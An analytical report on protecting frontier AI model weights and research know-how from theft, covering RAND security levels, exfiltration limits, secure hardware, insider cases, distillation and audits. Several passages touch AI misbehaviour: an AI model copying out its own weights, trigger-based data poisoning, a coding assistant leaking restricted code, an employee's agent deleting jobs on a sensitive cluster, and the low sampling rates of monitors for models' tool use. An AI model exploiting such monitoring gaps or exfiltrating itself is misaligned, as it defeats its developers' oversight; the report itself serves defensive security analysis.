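RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a limit as the last line of defence because it works even if nobody notices the theft. It would also slow down an AI model that tried to copy out its own weights, which they count as a kind of insider threat.

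A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a terabyte on a portable drive, so SL4 and SL5 also restrict devices and people. The company sometimes has to move weights between buildings, and the draft standard requires any transfer too big for the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, since the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data, and the draft doesn't resolve that problem.

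Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights. One was extra training to make a model harder to compress. It made compression only 3–10% harder, so a 14-hour theft would take at most about an hour and a half longer if the stolen copy grew in proportion.

Another defence periodically changes the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo the changes and demonstrated it with little computation on one layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model at once looked much harder.

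The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark was still readable after further training. The researchers considered this the most promising of the three, but did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it could help a company trace a leak if its model appeared on a public website. It wouldn't help if a state ran the model in secret, because the company would have no stolen copy to examine.

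### Why customers prevent a complete seal

Any limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers to customers, and the room needed depends on what those answers contain. The table uses Brown and colleagues' estimates of the data each user might receive in a day to show how many users a model could serve under a limit of 10 megabits per second if the traffic were spread evenly.

| What each user receives in a day | Data per user | Users served |
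|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 bits | 3.6 million |
| The text and one image | 12 million bits | About 71,000 |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million bits | About 3,600 |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion bits | About 93 |

Text fits under a fairly low limit on outbound data, but video does not. If separate models produce the speech and images, the company can run them on other machines and let only text leave the servers that hold the language model.

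Even for text, a very tight limit on outgoing data would be impractical. To make a 16-fold compressed copy of the weights take two years to steal, the company would have to limit it to about 8 kilobits per second, enough for around 2,900 text users. A service with 100 million daily users would then need about 35,000 copies of the model, each with its own limit, and an intruder who controlled many of them could steal a different part of the weights from each.

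A public service therefore has to combine a looser limit with close monitoring. Monitoring its servers should be easier than monitoring an office network, because they do only one job and their traffic has a predictable format. But the amount of work they do varies widely, and an intruder may be able to hide in the variation.

The draft SL5 standard avoids the problem by banning publicly accessible components from the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can automate research, a company will gain more from using a leading model internally than from selling access to it. Until then, a company that wants SL5 has to give up selling access to the protected model.

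A company can't protect its weights by keeping one copy in an SL5 building and serving customers from a less secure one, because an attacker would steal the less protected copy. Companies often serve models from rented accelerators in other firms' data centres, and the weights stay in those machines' memory for long periods. Jain and colleagues note that the companies control the software on these machines but not the hardware around it. SL5 therefore suits a model that the company keeps to itself, perhaps while it sells a less capable one.

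### Secure hardware

Better hardware could reduce the risk of serving a model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next important step for protecting weights, although it wasn't yet ready for production. Major chip makers and cloud companies now offer it, but its protection is incomplete.

Jain and colleagues point out that confidential computing controls who can read an accelerator's main memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Someone who can attach equipment to the chip may therefore be able to read the weights. They also report that confidential computing makes responses about 10–20% slower, and that most companies serve their models without it. Their software, CloakLM, scatters the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This slows responses only a little, but it can't stop an attacker who controls the serving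 software. They say CloakLM is meant to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

SL5 would require the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controlled the computer it was plugged into. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection. Chip makers' security guarantees also exclude physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker might combine individually harmless ones in an order that leaks the weights. Researchers have proposed having the chip check the whole sequence, but nobody knows whether this is practical for all the work an AI company does.

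Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical design, the secure weight module. It would be a sealed device that the weights never left, and all the computing would happen inside it. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. An attacker would have far fewer components to exploit than in an ordinary server, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the most important parts worked as intended. The paper's experts ranked the module as their eighth most important priority.

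Tamper-resistant devices already protect cryptographic keys, but they contain fairly simple chips. A similar module for model weights would need to hold a full AI accelerator. Leading firms estimate that making it resistant to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. Its designers also have to find a way to update it without creating an opening for attackers, and decide who should hold its keys.

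The hardest problem may be distillation, in which someone collects enough of a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Decades of research have shown how a device can use a cryptographic key without revealing it, but there is no equivalent body of work for AI models. The module could give less detailed answers, add some randomness or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but the first two make the answers less useful to honest customers. Even a perfect module would protect only the weights, and a competitor might still copy some of the model's abilities.

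### Whether to prepare for SL5 now

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should develop the means to reach SL5 now, whether or not anyone uses them immediately. If national security suddenly depended on protecting an AI model from a leading state, building the protection would take years. Preparing would not in itself slow AI development, because companies could carry on as before until they needed the protection.

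Nevo doesn't expect companies to build secure data centres on their own. An AI company suffers only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Nevo proposes that the government start with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. The pilot facilities would test the technology and could protect a model that was found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

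Much of this case comes from a small group of people. Nevo was first author on RAND's report and a senior author on the paper by Gekker and colleagues. Three of that paper's other authors work for Irregular, a security company that could gain from wider AI security standards, as the paper discloses.

The main objection is that isolation would slow down research and serving. In a weight enclave, researchers can't write code interactively, and every program has to pass tests before it runs. They can't use wireless devices in the protected rooms or easily train a model across several sites. At SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. If one company accepts these rules and its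 rivals don't, it may lose the lead it is trying to protect. Companies might prepare for SL5 and then never put it into effect, or adopt something weaker and call it SL5.

Another objection is that no level of security can stop a leading state. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation, while others thought SL3's measures would be enough against everyone. Nobody can settle this with evidence yet, because there is no SL5 facility to test.

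SL5 could be worthwhile even if a state would eventually defeat it. Zhang cites an estimate that downloadable models are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If SL5 delayed a theft by two years, the thief would get a model with little commercial value. SL5 would also force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on a single company. The delay is less reassuring if the model could help someone build a weapon, because that ability stays dangerous after better models appear.

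The objections to implementing SL5 are much stronger than the objections to preparing for it. Pilot facilities and early talks with chip makers would cost far less than full-scale data centres, and would show how much isolation slows people down. It makes sense to start with these and to postpone spending tens of billions until a red team using a state's methods has tested a pilot.

However, if a company waits to switch on SL5 until it has trained a dangerous model, the weights could spend up to six months under weaker protection, and a theft in that time could not be undone. To avoid this gap, the company would have to decide at least six months before the model became worth stealing, when it could only guess how capable the model would be.

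## Protecting research data and know-how

A company that has secured its weights still has to protect what its staff know about training the next model. If its researchers discover that changing the order of the training data halves the computing power needed, one of them can explain the idea in a sentence over dinner, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop that.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and design know-how "algorithmic insights". These insights include ways of training a model, improving it after training and running it more cheaply. The same insight usually exists in code on laptops, design documents, chat messages, slides for managers, and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A thief needs only one of these, so the company has to protect them all. Raw datasets are not insights by this definition, and they are easier to guard because they are files.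 But a record of failed experiments is valuable know-how, since it shows a rival what not to try.

Valuable insights can be easy to steal. For example, the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The technique in the example would therefore give a rival about eight months of average progress.

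### Forty-four routes to an idea

RAND's study drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed remotely. The experts judged whether each method of attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and how well defences could counter it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and looked for gaps between attack and defence to find where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts.

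The study identified 44 attack routes in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting an unpatched laptop |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking a researcher out of a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Stealing a key that the sign-in system relies on |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy of a document |
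| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out a researcher at a conference |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over somebody's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Setting up a fake supplier |

Thirty-eight of the routes come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. Five of the six new ones involve people or surveillance: coaxing information out of employees, exploiting former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, hiding recording devices inside it, and reading screens. Few of these would help a thief copy terabytes of weights. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets in response to a particular trigger.

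The experts rated attacking through people, and exploiting the defender's own mistakes with staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. They were most worried about employees who reveal something without realising it is sensitive. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and a spy at a conference can steer a friendly technical conversation towards the details they want.

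This finding is convincing for accidental leaks, because exploiting them takes hardly any skill. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around. The finding is less convincing for planting a spy on the staff. RAND's earlier experts estimated that even a criminal gang had at most a 20% chance of getting an agent hired, and an amateur would presumably do worse.

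### One technique, 200 people and five levels

Each of RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. They build on the security levels for model weights. An insight that needs protecting might be a technique for halving the cost of training that 200 people at the company know.

At ISL1, all 200 can still know it. The company installs attack-detection software on their laptops, blocks macros (small programs inside office documents), and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that specifically cover research insights.

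At ISL2, managers share the technique only with teams that need it. This depends on the managers' discipline because the company has no formal system for dividing up knowledge yet. Staff may not send details by text message or personal email, and anyone who leaves returns their devices and loses access immediately. The company also avoids training its public models on documents that describe the technique, because a model might output the details to a customer.

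ISL3 makes the division formal by putting the technique in a "compartment", a body of information with its own codeword and a list of people allowed to see it. The company's sign-in system enforces the list, and software monitors information moving between compartments. Researchers can't use their own laptops or USB drives for this work. The company screens new employees and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden large increase in the number of files someone opens.

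At ISL4, each compartment has separate encryption keys, so an intruder who obtains one set can't read the other compartments. The operating system tags protected files and anything derived from them, and stops them from going to unauthorised places. No one can open the most sensitive material alone. People work in rooms without Wi-Fi or personal phones, and guards may search them on the way out. The company can also set a "canary trap" by giving different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that if one turns up elsewhere, it knows whose copy leaked.

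At ISL5, people with access to the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them. They need a government security clearance or equivalent vetting, and may discuss the technique only in approved rooms. Compartments also use different suppliers, so one compromised supplier doesn't expose them all.

RAND doesn't specify how many people should know an insight at each level. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each person who knows the whole technique has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year.

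| Level | People who know the whole technique | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | 200 | 87% |
| ISL2 | 80 | 55% |
| ISL3 | 30 | 26% |
| ISL4 | 15 | 14% |
| ISL5 | 8 | 8% |

The other measures should also make each person less likely to leak the technique, but the table leaves this out to show the effect of telling fewer people. If training halved each person's chance of leaking the technique but all 200 people still knew it, the overall chance of a leak would fall only to 63%.

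After the move from ISL1 to ISL2, the 120 people who learned the technique will still know it. The lower figures apply only to the company's next discovery, or to later improvements it hasn't yet shared. The company therefore has to decide how sensitive an idea is before the idea spreads, when it may not yet know how well the idea works.

Some ideas are also hard to divide. A company can split a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code among several teams, but anyone who hears a one-sentence idea knows all of it. The company could give most engineers a tool that applies the idea without explaining it, although anyone able to read the tool's code might work it out. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code can undermine these divisions by suggesting restricted code to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

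### What secrecy costs

ISL1 and ISL2 cost little, and defence contractors already work under rules similar to ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 would affect researchers' personal lives as well as their work. At ISL4, researchers would need approval for foreign trips, have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and be allowed to work remotely only from approved offices. The company would also review their papers and social media posts. At ISL5, it would ban all remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on or next to the site. Access may also be limited to people cleared by one country, which would exclude many foreign researchers.

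Dividing knowledge also makes research less productive. AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas, which is difficult if nobody is allowed to work in two compartments. Two teams might repeat the same failed experiment, or each have half of a discovery that neither can complete.

The experts broadly agreed that these costs were high but disagreed about whether the protection justified them. Specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while most former intelligence staff thought them essential against state attackers. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the panel was better qualified to judge how thieves work than how much secrecy would slow research.

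Strict rules could cause leaks if researchers resign over them and take their knowledge to a competitor. A secure building that takes years to construct makes little sense to protect one technique worth eight months of progress. ISL5 is easier to justify for a company that expects a steady supply of valuable discoveries, or for an insight that would stay dangerous for much longer because it would help people build weapons.

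### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential designs through his work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from them into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month of his first upload, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China.

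Google had two-factor sign-in, restricted the files to staff whose jobs related to them, and logged uploads. It also had software to flag suspicious transfers, which RAND places at ISL3. Another system raised an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else. Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office to make him appear to be working there.

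Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company. It then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

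These details are allegations from the indictment, but in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and left the others in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

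On 1 September, a judge sentenced former Google engineer Ding to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

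Ding's access was legitimate, so stronger sign-in would not have stopped him. The clipboard controls in ISL3 or the file tagging in ISL4 might have blocked his method, though neither would have prevented him from memorising a design. More simply, Google could have limited the damage by searching his older logs when it caught the December upload, which would have exposed the rest at once. Looking only for foreign agents could also miss a thief like Ding, since the court found no proof that he was working for any government.

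### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can benefit from a company's research by distilling the company's model, which requires no insider or break-in. The rival asks the model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. If the original model's reasoning is visible, the rival can copy that too. Companies also legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

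In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from leading American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

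The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on customers in China and hide their identities. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but are little help here. If a token takes four bytes, a billion tokens could be sent in about 53 minutes under a limit of 10 megabits per second. The answers are also what the company sells. A developer can't rely on being harder to copy than its competitors either, because the agencies say these companies try to take the best features of every leading American model. These companies are targeted attackers, but they can get much of what they want as customers.

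The evidence that large-scale copying took place is stronger than the evidence that it is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, as the agencies claim. The agencies infer the latter from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much of any model's ability came from copied answers. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

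The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's own technical report had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". They attribute the company's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation.

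To detect distillation, the agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a business. A careful rival can avoid both signs by spreading its questions over many accounts. A million questions spread over 2,000 accounts is only 500 per account, which may look like ordinary use. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see.

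They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so the answers are less useful for training. But customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies already check for such countermeasures.

Distillation copies what a model can do but usually reveals much less about how its developer trained it. A rival could copy some of the abilities that the 200 employees' technique helped produce without learning the technique. To prevent this copying, the company would have to keep its best model for internal use or sell it only to customers it trusted.

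### Science and outside scrutiny

The strict levels also conflict with the openness that AI research has depended on. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other companies built their models on it. The same year, researchers published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, which later made language models more useful and better at following their developers' intentions. If they had kept the method secret, other companies' models might have been less safe. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims, because they may need to know how the developer trained the model.

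Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe RAND's framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive". It sets out what protecting an insight from a particular attacker would probably require, but leaves each organisation to decide which insights to protect. The researchers accept that publishing some insights could benefit science, and that whether to spread general improvements in AI is highly contested. From ISL2 upwards, the framework also includes protection for whistleblowers.

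This is a fair answer to the charge that RAND wants all AI research kept secret, but it doesn't settle who decides what to keep secret. A company gains from keeping a technique from its competitors, while much of the harm falls on other researchers and the public, so companies will probably keep too much secret. They could reduce the harm by publishing safety methods that don't reveal how to build a more capable model, and by letting vetted outside experts examine the rest inside the secure rooms. But some safety methods also make models more capable, and a company would have to choose between withholding those to keep its lead and sharing them so that others can make their models safer.

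## Judging whether the protection is good enough

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a company whose model weights have been stolen may not notice. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international panel of experts, reports no confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights as of December 2025. This is less reassuring if victims often fail to detect thefts.

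Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a particular model. If the victim would have discovered such a theft 90% of the time, the lack of a discovery lowers the chance to about 4%. If the victim would have discovered it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 28%. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for more than a year on average, so a theft from early 2026 could easily still be undiscovered.

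Some faults also remove the evidence that would reveal them. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name, puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged. While the filters were off, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its models helping small groups make known biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic later raised the rating to low because it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.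 A search of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse.

### Audits, red teams, bounties and reviews

A company that wants better evidence than silence can have its defences tested in several ways.

| Method | What it can show | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | The company has the controls that a standard requires | Whether those controls would stop a capable attacker |
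| Red team | A working route to the data | Routes the team had no time, skill or permission to try |
| Bug bounty | Flaws that many outsiders can find | Flaws outside the rules, or worth more to another buyer |
| Outside review | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims | Anything the company did not disclose |

An auditor visiting Google in 2022 would have found two-factor sign-in, restricted files and upload logs, even as Linwei Ding was copying the company's chip designs. Auditors also usually check only samples. If 10 of a company's 1,000 accounts lack a second factor and the auditor examines 25 at random, there is a 78% chance of missing all ten, while an attacker needs to find only one. Audits are still an inexpensive way to catch neglected basics, so they are more useful against opportunists than against spies.

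A red team that reaches the data proves that the defences can fail and shows how. The company learns much less if the team fails. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the company has a 60% chance of passing a test of ten attempts. But an attacker who kept trying every week would probably get in within a year. To be 95% confident that the chance per attempt was below 1%, the company would need to see 299 attempts fail in a row.

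AI makes that many attempts affordable. The median cost per run in the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000. But the same model would make every attempt, and it might miss the same weakness each time. Human testers can't use some of the methods that spies can, such as bribing an employee, threatening someone's family or breaking into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test.

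A company can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, and 5 are the same. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all of them, which suggests a total of 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. This is usually an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

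A test also doesn't improve protection until someone fixes the flaws it finds. An employee of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The blogger reports that Anthropic has fixed some of them.

Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. They run all year and attract people with very different skills. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that a participant in one such programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. But if a bounty brings in few reports, that may only mean that no skilled people are looking, or that those who find flaws are selling them elsewhere, since a $20,000 bounty would not tempt somebody who could sell the same exploit for $500,000.

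Outside reviewers can question a company's reasoning as well as its software. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the arrangement evidently left room for disagreement. The review covered the automation of research, but reviews of weight security could use the same terms. They would need them because a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences.

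### Attacker effort, detection and eviction

A company can judge its protection by measuring how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to reach the data from a stated starting point, how long the company takes to notice, and how long it then takes to remove the attacker completely. These measurements help predict whether a thief would succeed, which a company can't judge by counting controls or blocked emails. A red team can measure all three if it starts from an ordinary employee's laptop and the security staff don't know about the exercise.

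A company has to consider these measurements together. Suppose an intruder needs 20 hours to reach the weights and 14 hours to copy a compressed version through a limit on outgoing data. If the company takes 24 hours to notice the intrusion and 8 more to evict the intruder, it stops the theft with two hours to spare. If AI agents cut the time to reach the weights to three hours, the intruder finishes copying 15 hours before the eviction. The protection now fails even though the company responds as quickly as before, so the company has to repeat the test whenever attackers' tools improve.

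Median detection time can mislead. A company that notices eight out of ten test intrusions within an hour and never notices the other two has a median of an hour or less, yet a fifth of intruders can take as long as they like. The company should report the share of exercises in which it evicted the intruder before they finished copying the data. An eviction is complete only when every foothold is gone.

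Detection also depends on how much activity a company monitors. Anthropic checks samples of its internal AI traffic for misbehaviour by its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor covers 25% of the significant actions taken by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the second category. If a harmful operation there took 100 exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have an 18% chance of checking at least one. For 1,000 exchanges, the chance would be 86%, though the monitor could still fail to flag a harmful exchange that it checked.

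In another case, this monitoring did not cover an employee's AI agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, but there would have been no such sign if the agent had copied data instead.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for withstanding criminal gangs and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account outside the newspaper. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter supplied the ratings, which Reuters could not verify. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, went further, saying on the record that "Anthropic and OpenAI are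 not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the rating's precision, since outsiders can't see whether two people really approve each request for the weights or whether engineers bypass the rule. But missing information can make a rating too high as well as too low, and Anthropic hasn't published an internal assessment that puts it at SL4.

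Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports the same conclusion as the newspaper. The company calls its current protections ASL-3, its own standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. According to both the blogger and Faisal, the report says these protections are meant to keep out criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. "Sophisticated insiders" and states with new chains of zero-days are out of scope. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so a company that leaves the most capable ones out of scope can hardly claim to meet it in full. Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, had good enough security against the out-of-scope attackers.

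The report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers can therefore see that the company has the right kinds of control but can't judge how well the controls work. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but was reassured overall, provided that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". He had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all.

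The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner. It comes mainly from the two unnamed people and Rosen, though an earlier outside report on data centres is consistent with their accounts. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* cites the report's authors as saying that intruders could steal models from today's leading sites, and probably from those under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. TIME saw only a redacted version of the report.

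Given all this, SL3 is a plausible upper limit for both companies, and SL4 is very unlikely. A leading state that wanted their weights would probably have a good chance of getting them.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because its computing is spread over more and more providers, some with weaker security than others, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to copy its models. A rival who can distil a model for $2 million has no reason to spend $10 million stealing the weights, but theft becomes the cheaper option if better defences raise the cost of distillation to $15 million.

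The companies now hold another secret that states would want. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A thief could use these discoveries by stealing the notes on them, without needing the weights. The discoveries will lose value as organisations switch to newer encryption, but adversaries are already storing intercepted data in the hope of reading it later, and the switch would not protect some of that data.

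### What the developers promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights, such as central control over software updates. For a model that could help a well-funded team design new weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at SL4.

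However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its firm plans are more modest: to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, and fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

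Anthropic argues that a careful developer which stops to improve its safeguards may fall behind careless ones. For theft, this is convincing when several companies have equally good models. Suppose three companies each have a 30% chance of a theft this year. The chance that a state gets at least one model is 66%. If one company reduces its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%, but if all three do, it falls to 14%. The argument fails for a company that is clearly ahead, because the thief can't get an equivalent model from anybody else. A developer therefore can't consistently say both that its model is far better than its rivals' and that protecting it would achieve little.

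Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 also used RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for the first dangerous capabilities in biology and cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 did not use RAND's scale. It required stronger security for models rated "High" and said that development of "Critical" ones should stop until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2's cyber abilities the top rating, "Critical", so outsiders have good reason to ask what controls it specified and who has tested them.

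### Three incidents at AI companies

None of the three incidents below is known to have reached model weights.

| Incident | What was reached | What the company says was not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Several Anthropic models, through a stolen key | Weights and customer data |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Salary records and internal messages, according to Cathedral; some customer contact and account details, according to Anthropic | Weights, source code and conversations |
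| Arrest of an OpenAI engineer, October 2026 | Unknown; he is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room | No sign of access to weights |

In the first case, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting feedback and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use the models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut them off within 90 minutes. Those 90 minutes were less than half a per cent of the time the model was exposed, so a faster response would have made almost no difference, while noticing a week earlier would have halved the exposure. Anthropic could end their access for good because the contractors could ask the model questions but couldn't copy it.

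Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, an eSecurity Planet article of October 2026, reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of the bug bounty. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The 12 hours are a useful measurement of how hard it was to enter the business systems even if Cathedral did break the rules, because a criminal would have ignored them. They don't show whether an attacker could have got from there to the weights, or how long that would have taken.

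TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights, but a recorder in a meeting room would capture other secrets, such as plans and research ideas. The arrested engineer has pleaded not guilty.

All three statements about what the intruders did not reach come from the companies. They are more credible where the intruder's route gave only limited access, as with an API key, than where they rely on searching logs for signs of an intruder. The small number of public cases is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, since companies can keep many of them quiet.

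### Leaving insiders out of the threat model

Anthropic began excluding sophisticated insiders in May 2025. About a week before it put ASL-3 into effect, the company changed its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights. Critics accused Anthropic of weakening the standard just before having to meet it.

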